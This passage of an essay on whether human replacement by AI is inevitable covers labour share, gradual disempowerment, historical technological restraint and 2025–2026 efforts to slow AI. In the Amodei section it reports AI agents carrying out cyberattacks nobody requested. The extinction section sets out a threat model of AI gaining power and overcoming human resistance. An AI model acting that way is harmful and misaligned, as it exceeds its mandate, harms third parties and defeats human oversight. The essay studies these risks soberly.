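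Horses were replaced even though they still had a comparative advantage in pulling things. Smith explains that keeping them took urban land and human labour that had become more valuable elsewhere, so their work was, in effect, no longer worth the cost of their upkeep.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee think that people can avoid being replaced as horses were, most obviously because some customers want to be served by people. Fans watch human athletes, and patients form bonds with their therapists. But people still keep horses too, largely for leisure and in much smaller numbers than before. Restrepo doubts that being served by a person would be worth much if a machine were far better, and asks whether parents would deny a sick child the best treatment because a machine provided it. Nobody knows how many jobs such preferences could support.

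Unlike horses, people can also own the machines. If human labour became worthless, all income would go to owners. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorest half of a society generally owns little more than 5% of its wealth. If that half received 5% of all income, its members would get a tenth of the average income. The economy would have to grow tenfold for them to live as well as the average person does now, and even then people who owned nothing would have no income.

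Voters could change that. Alaskans voted two to one to create a fund from the state's oil revenue, and the fund paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people who get no help from their government can revolt. These are strong reasons to think that people could lose their work and still have an income, but they depend on people still having political power.

### Labour's share of income in 2026

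Some see the latest American income figures as a sign that machines have begun replacing people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) reports that workers received the smallest share of income since the series began in 1947.

Most of the fall in U.S. workers' share of national income came too early for today's AI to have caused it. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts the share at 63.9% at the start of 2000, and *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows it mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. So about seven of the eleven percentage points were lost more than a decade before ChatGPT appeared. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Barr, a Federal Reserve official, dates the start of the decline to 2001. AI could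 have contributed to the drop of the past few years, but a national total can't separate its effect from other causes. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the economist Gregory Daco thinks even the recent productivity gains predate AI.

A falling labour share doesn't show that workers are getting poorer either. If labour's share falls from 63.9% to 52.8%, a 21% rise in output per hour keeps hourly pay level, and any growth beyond that raises it. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, because the automation that reduced the share also made workers more productive. They think further automation should raise wages in all twelve rich countries they studied.

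The relatively low unemployment that Crosby mentions is not reassuring either, because employment figures from before machines can do most jobs are little help in predicting what will happen afterwards. The number of American horses was also high in 1900, shortly before cars and tractors began to replace them.

### AI as normal technology

Even if machines could do most jobs, employers might take decades to use them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They expect it to transform the economy, but only as fast as people change how they work. They distinguish three stages: the invention of new methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by firms and individuals. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a laboratory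 breakthrough can't transform the economy by itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control, and they expect directing and checking AI to make up a growing part of every job. They reject the idea that technology determines its own future. They describe AI that is advanced but not superintelligent, but they don't claim that progress will stop there, and they decline to predict what would come next.

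In July 2026 Narayanan defended this view before an audience of AI researchers. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that no milestone a company might reach in its lab will "suddenly put us all out of work". He expects future jobs to be radically different, and advises people to build skills that complement AI. People who expect to be replaced within a few years might instead rush to make money before their skills become worthless. If they are wrong, he says, they will have wasted perhaps the best time in history to learn.

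He is probably right that machines won't replace everyone at a single moment. A superhuman AI researcher would speed up invention, but hospitals would still need to test new systems, regulators would have to approve them, and robots would have to improve before they could replace nurses or plumbers. The sudden drops in pay that Restrepo describes are compatible with this because they affect one skill at a time.

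Slow adoption is a weaker argument against eventual replacement. Factories had to be redesigned before they could make good use of electricity, but AI that can do everything a remote employee does might fit into existing jobs and do much of the work of reorganising a firm. Narayanan says his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that keeps improving itself, a possibility he takes seriously but doesn't worry much about. Four months after his talk, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of improvement had doubled, mostly because of AI. That makes the exception harder to dismiss, though it doesn't prove him wrong.

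### Losing control without a takeover

Property and votes protect people only as long as institutions respect them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over institutions without any AI seizing power, a process they call gradual disempowerment. Firms, governments and cultures have mostly had to serve people because they needed people to function. That dependence weakens as AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in one role after another.

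- **Firms** replace their workers, and later the managers who decide what to make and buy.
- **Governments** that can run on taxes from machines, and defend themselves with machines, have less reason to care what their citizens want. Officials who let AI draft and apply the laws may also lose the ability to check its work.
- **Culture** has always depended on people to keep it going, so ideas that left a whole society unable to feed itself tended to disappear. If AI produces both the food and most of what people read and watch, harmful ideas can spread without that check.

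Machines could replace people even if nobody wants them to. If one firm lets AI make decisions in seconds while its rival waits for managers to meet, the faster firm will tend to win, even if managers at both would prefer to stay in charge. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder for people to protect their interests in others. For example, citizens who no longer earn wages have less money to influence politics, and a government that doesn't need them has less reason to give them money.

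*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, objects that people can lose their wages without losing economic power. As long as AIs own nothing, all income goes to people who own capital, and even if AIs earned wages, governments could tax them. People would still choose which culture to pay for. Competition doesn't obviously require anyone to let AIs own property, since an owner can tell an AI to make as much money as possible and still keep the profits.

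According to the notes, it is therefore much more likely that a few people would end up with most of the power than that everyone would lose it. The main AI companies and countries such as the United States and China have only dozens of leaders between them. If their AIs gave them honest advice, these leaders would see the danger coming, and they are few enough to agree on how to avoid it. But this assumes that AI reliably does what its owners intend. Everyone else would also still lose control, though to other people rather than to machines.

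One proposed remedy is to give each person an AI that represents their interests. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a reply by a co-author of the paper, supports this but argues that it isn't enough, because companies and states would have AI representatives too, and could afford better ones. Large companies now rely on human thinking, so one clever person can sometimes outwit them. A cheap personal AI is less likely to outwit the best system a company can buy. The reply concludes that people would still need a state committed to protecting their power.

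Others doubt that people would give up their influence without resisting. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes feedback that makes matters worse but almost none that slows the process. Workers can strike, voters can back parties that oppose AI, and countries with different institutions can take different paths. He thinks that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious conflict before the technology arrives. Highly skilled professionals, who have much to lose from AI, may be better at organising than the workers machines displaced in the past.

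This is a good objection to treating the outcome as certain, but it works best early on. A strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the strikers, and soldiers' refusal to fire on a crowd matters only if the government still relies on soldiers. People who wait until machines can do everything may have lost the means to resist. There is plenty of time to act before then if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption takes decades, but there may not be if AI can replace most office workers within a few years.

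David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, doesn't think the outcome is inevitable. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* summarises four steps he recommends: tracking AI's influence, regulating it, making it easier for people to organise and, less concretely, learning how to steer civilisation as a whole.

### Extinction

People could lose their jobs and political power and still live comfortably, so extinction would require more than those losses. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one possible route, in which AI takes over paid work until people can't afford what they need to survive. Unemployment alone wouldn't have that effect, because people without work in the machine economy could still grow food and trade with one another, as in Restrepo's zone without AI. They would starve only if they also lost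 the land, water and energy they needed to do this.

Markets have deprived people of necessities before. Smith mentions that growing crops for sale is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century. For markets to cause extinction this way, they would have to deprive people in every country, with no government, charity or wealthy owner stepping in. More productive machines could keep everyone alive with a smaller share of their output, so those in control would have to be unwilling to spare even a tiny fraction.

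The number of horses fell because their owners controlled whether they bred and whether they lived. Nobody has that power over people in general. Machines might acquire it, if Sutton is right that the most intelligent things gain power, but to cause extinction they would also need goals that conflicted with human survival and the ability to overcome human resistance and any AI still on the human side. A superintelligence with badly chosen goals might well meet these conditions, which makes extinction a serious danger. But being better than people at every job does not determine what goals machines have or how securely people control them.

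### Merging with machines

Some people who expect machines to overtake us hope to keep up by merging with them, through implants or by copying their minds into computers. This assumes that the technology will work and be ready in time. Copying a brain will probably take longer than building human-level AI. The reply on AI representatives suggests that it will be easier "to upload Google, than to upload you", since much of a company already consists of rules and records.

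Merging with machines might not keep people competitive. In Restrepo's model, human and machine work add together once machines can do everything, so a person merged with a machine would produce only what the two would produce separately, and the person's contribution would be worth no more than before. Merging would give a person an advantage only if the combination could do something that neither could do alone.

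Merger with machines would be inevitable only if everyone accepted it or those who refused died out. Some people would surely refuse, for religious reasons or because they doubted that a copy of their mind would still be them. As long as they could support themselves, or others were willing to support them, they could live alongside enhanced people.

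## Historical and recent cases of restraint

People who call advanced AI inevitable often point to inventions that several people made independently, while those who want to stop it point to human cloning, germ warfare and other things that societies could have pursued but mostly didn't.

### Inventions made more than once

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person made independently at about the same time. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, for example, and Bell and Gray both invented the telephone. Ogburn and Thomas, two American sociologists, concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 examples. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily, he also noticed that scholars had been rediscovering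 this pattern since at least the early nineteenth century.

AI companies provided a new example in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a widely believed conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once, must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation on 26 October, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input on 16 October, ten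 days before OpenAI's release. The conjecture would therefore probably have been refuted even if OpenAI had ignored it.

The two refutations may be less independent than they look, because the companies' models probably learned from much of the same mathematical literature. But that similarity also makes it less likely that a single company's restraint would be enough, because another leading AI company can probably do the same work soon afterwards.

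(Roughly) Daily points out that a list of examples can't show how common independent invention is. Ogburn and Thomas did not count the inventions that only one person made, and there may have been many, since the United States alone had issued its millionth patent by 1911. But people often abandon an invention when somebody else announces it first, so many near-duplicates never reach such a list.

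In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton argues that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are concentrating on the problem. Governments can't do much about knowledge that already exists, but they can reduce the number of people working on a problem by withdrawing money or making the work illegal. They can also allow a discovery and restrict its use.

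### Five technologies held back

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which people could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but didn't pursue it because of concerns about harm that would mostly fall on others. One is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, for instance to offset global warming. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the value forgone at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. That figure is speculative, since nobody has tried geoengineering on a large scale. Five other cases have longer or better-documented records.

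Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Dozens of countries then outlawed human reproductive cloning, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly called for a ban in a nonbinding declaration. The United States has never passed a federal law against it. In 2002 a company linked to a UFO religion claimed to have cloned a baby but never produced evidence, and in the nearly thirty years since Dolly was announced, nobody has shown that they have cloned a human. Chinese scientists had cloned monkeys by 2018, so biology alone probably doesn't explain the lack of confirmed human clones. But people lose very little by forgoing human cloning. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and nearly everyone who wants a child has a safer way to have one.

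Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants will inherit, has more to offer, because it might prevent some serious diseases. The cheap editing tool CRISPR dates from 2012. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and had broad public support. Three years later, a journalist and the Chinese scientist He Jiankui himself, rather than an inspector, revealed that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and by the end of 2025 nobody else had announced such a birth. That year, however, an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to research whether embryo editing could be made safe.

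He Jiankui's breach shows that one determined person with a small team can defy a worldwide norm, but also that the norm can survive, since the three gene-edited children did not lead to an industry. But a ban on superintelligence might not survive even one breach if a single uncontrolled system could do irreversible harm.

President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969, and since 1975 an international convention has prohibited countries from developing or stockpiling them. More than 180 countries have joined, but the convention does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union, which had helped to negotiate it, secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people and could produce anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet authorities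 blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

No country has used biological weapons on a large scale in war since 1945, so restraint in using them has lasted much better than restraint in making them. The United States also gave up fairly little by holding back, because it had nuclear weapons and doubted that germs would be reliable on a battlefield.

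The treaty on nuclear testing shows how much restraint depends on detection. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from outside. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections, and they carried out hundreds more of those.

Nuclear power is a more expensive case of restraint. It is one of three cases that AI Impacts has studied in detail and summarised in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023). The others are geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. American utilities started almost no new reactors between the end of the 1970s and 2013 because of rising costs, stricter regulation and public opposition. Germany, which got nearly 30% of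 its electricity from nuclear power in 2000, passed laws to phase it out and closed its last three reactors in 2023. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, in a 2019 working paper, estimated that the phase-out cost about $12 billion a year, mostly from about 1,100 additional deaths a year caused by air pollution.

So a rich country can give up something valuable for decades, even when people die as a result. But neighbouring France kept its reactors and still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from them. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a closed American reactor, at Three Mile Island, to help power its data centres.

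The fifth case is supersonic passenger flight, which American regulators banned over land in 1973 because of sonic booms. Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic in about three and a half hours from 1976 until 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it. But Concorde burned so much fuel that only the British and French national airlines bought it, so it is hard to say how much restraint, rather than lack of demand, limited supersonic travel. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban.

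### How AI compares

| Technology | Profit at stake | Military value | Who could do it | Detecting a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small | None | Many laboratories | Hard |
| Heritable gene editing | Modest so far | Little | Many laboratories | Hard |
| Biological weapons | Almost none | Doubtful for countries with nuclear weapons | Dozens of countries | Very hard |
| Nuclear power | Large, but other fuels exist | Indirect | Dozens of countries | Easy |
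| Supersonic passenger flight | Doubtful | None | A few manufacturers | Very easy |
| The most advanced AI | Trillions of dollars a year | Potentially decisive | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese | Fairly easy while it needs giant data centres |

AI's profit and military value make it much harder to restrain than any of the others. Cloning has almost no commercial value, and power companies that gave up nuclear reactors could burn gas or coal. Biological weapons are the only one of the five with direct military value, and one of the two superpowers cheated on the ban for most of two decades. Nuclear weapons are closer to AI in this respect. Nine countries have them, so restraint limited their spread but did not keep them from being built.

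More encouragingly, governments would have far fewer organisations to watch in AI than in embryo editing. Thousands of laboratories could try to edit an embryo, but only a few companies can train the most advanced AI models, and those companies depend on a small number of chip manufacturers.

That advantage may not last. If algorithms keep becoming about three times as efficient every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years, few enough to fit inside an ordinary building. A limit on the size of data centres would therefore have to become stricter every year, or be combined with restrictions on algorithm research, which is much harder to detect.

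### What famous cases can show

Lists of restrained technologies have the same weakness as Ogburn and Thomas's list of inventions. AI Impacts looks for cases in which restraint worked, so it can show that restraint is possible and suggest what helps, but not how often restraint succeeds. Estimating that would require a list of every technology that people seriously tried to stop, including the failures. In 1899, for example, several governments agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. By 1911 Italy was dropping bombs from aeroplanes, and hardly anyone now remembers the agreement as a case of restraint.

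The selection may also omit some successes. If a government or company quietly drops an idea early, there may be no product, treaty or scandal for historians to write about. Nobody knows how many such cases there are, so it is hard to say whether a fuller list would make restraint look more or less common.

Nuclear power in Germany is a genuine case of restraint, and one such case is enough to refute the claim that people always build whatever they can profit from. It doesn't refute Mechanize's more careful argument, which covers only technologies that offer a quick and overwhelming advantage. None of the five technologies did, so they provide little evidence about what governments would do if they believed AI offered such an advantage.

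### Attempts to slow AI in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and strong public support. More than 71,000 people have signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians from left and right. The signatures show that support for a ban extends well beyond AI researchers, but the statement doesn't explain how to enforce one.

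A proposal the following month, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), included the full text of an example treaty. It acknowledged that verification could leak sensitive information and that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but argued that racing would be worse.

Companies retreated from restraint when they had to act alone. Since 2023, Anthropic's safety policy had committed it to pause if its safeguards fell too far behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that critics later cited this decision. In June, the company called for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

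This combination makes sense for a company in a trust dilemma, where holding back is worthwhile only if rivals do too, but also for one that wants to look responsible without giving anything up. Public statements aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because a company that calls for a coordinated pause gives up nothing until someone agrees to it.

Many people inside the laboratories want governments to provide that coordination. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI down if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described an emerging consensus that progress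 might soon have to slow, but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

The same month, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out a detailed scenario called Plan A, which the group recommends rather than predicts. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040 through what Axios' *First look* (2026) calls a "verified slowdown". Companies in several countries develop AI slowly while each side checks the other.

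In the Plan A scenario, humans keep control, but only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo. Even an ambitious plan to restrain AI can therefore accept that machines will replace most workers. Whether society can stop AI depends on whether the aim is to prevent the loss of jobs or the loss of human control.

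In September Amodei joined the calls for slower progress, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). He had earlier called even a substantial slowdown untenable in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He says he changed course because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

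The US government chose to let AI companies regulate themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord on 29 September, which Trump called "morally binding". The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but not for slower development. Amodei signed it and told reporters that it was only a start.

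On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories include founders of the campaign group PauseAI, but also Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, who wants AI to advance faster. The statement doesn't ask for a pause, and its signatories would not agree on one, so it is evidence of distrust in one company rather than of support for restraint.

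### Delay and permanent refusal

None of the historical cases has lasted long enough to show that a society can refuse a technology forever rather than delay it for a long time. The restraint on human cloning is about thirty years old, and American regulators banned supersonic flight over land for about fifty years before a president ordered them to lift the ban. Restraint can last indefinitely only if the yearly chance of somebody breaking it keeps falling, as the earlier calculation showed.

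Most campaigners ask only for a delay, and sometimes a delay is enough. In 1974 biologists agreed to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different species. They met the following year to agree on safety rules, then resumed the work. The pause was short and involved few laboratories, and the scientists largely agreed on what they needed to find out. People who want to slow AI, by contrast, do not agree on how long safety research will take.

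The delays proposed or adopted so far are short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" but proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly better model to improve future ones. Anthropic would start with a voluntary wait of 14 days. It had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much time each measure would gain.

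| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, if kept up as AI accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

He estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Amodei calls the same delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a delay can erase much of a company's lead over its rivals while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*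 (2026). This suggests that investors didn't mind the delay, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and after reading the plan's details he revised the lower speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

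Lifland also wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland expects it to take many years. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Even a delay of a year or two would therefore erase the lead, unless China also slowed down or export controls on chips held it further back.
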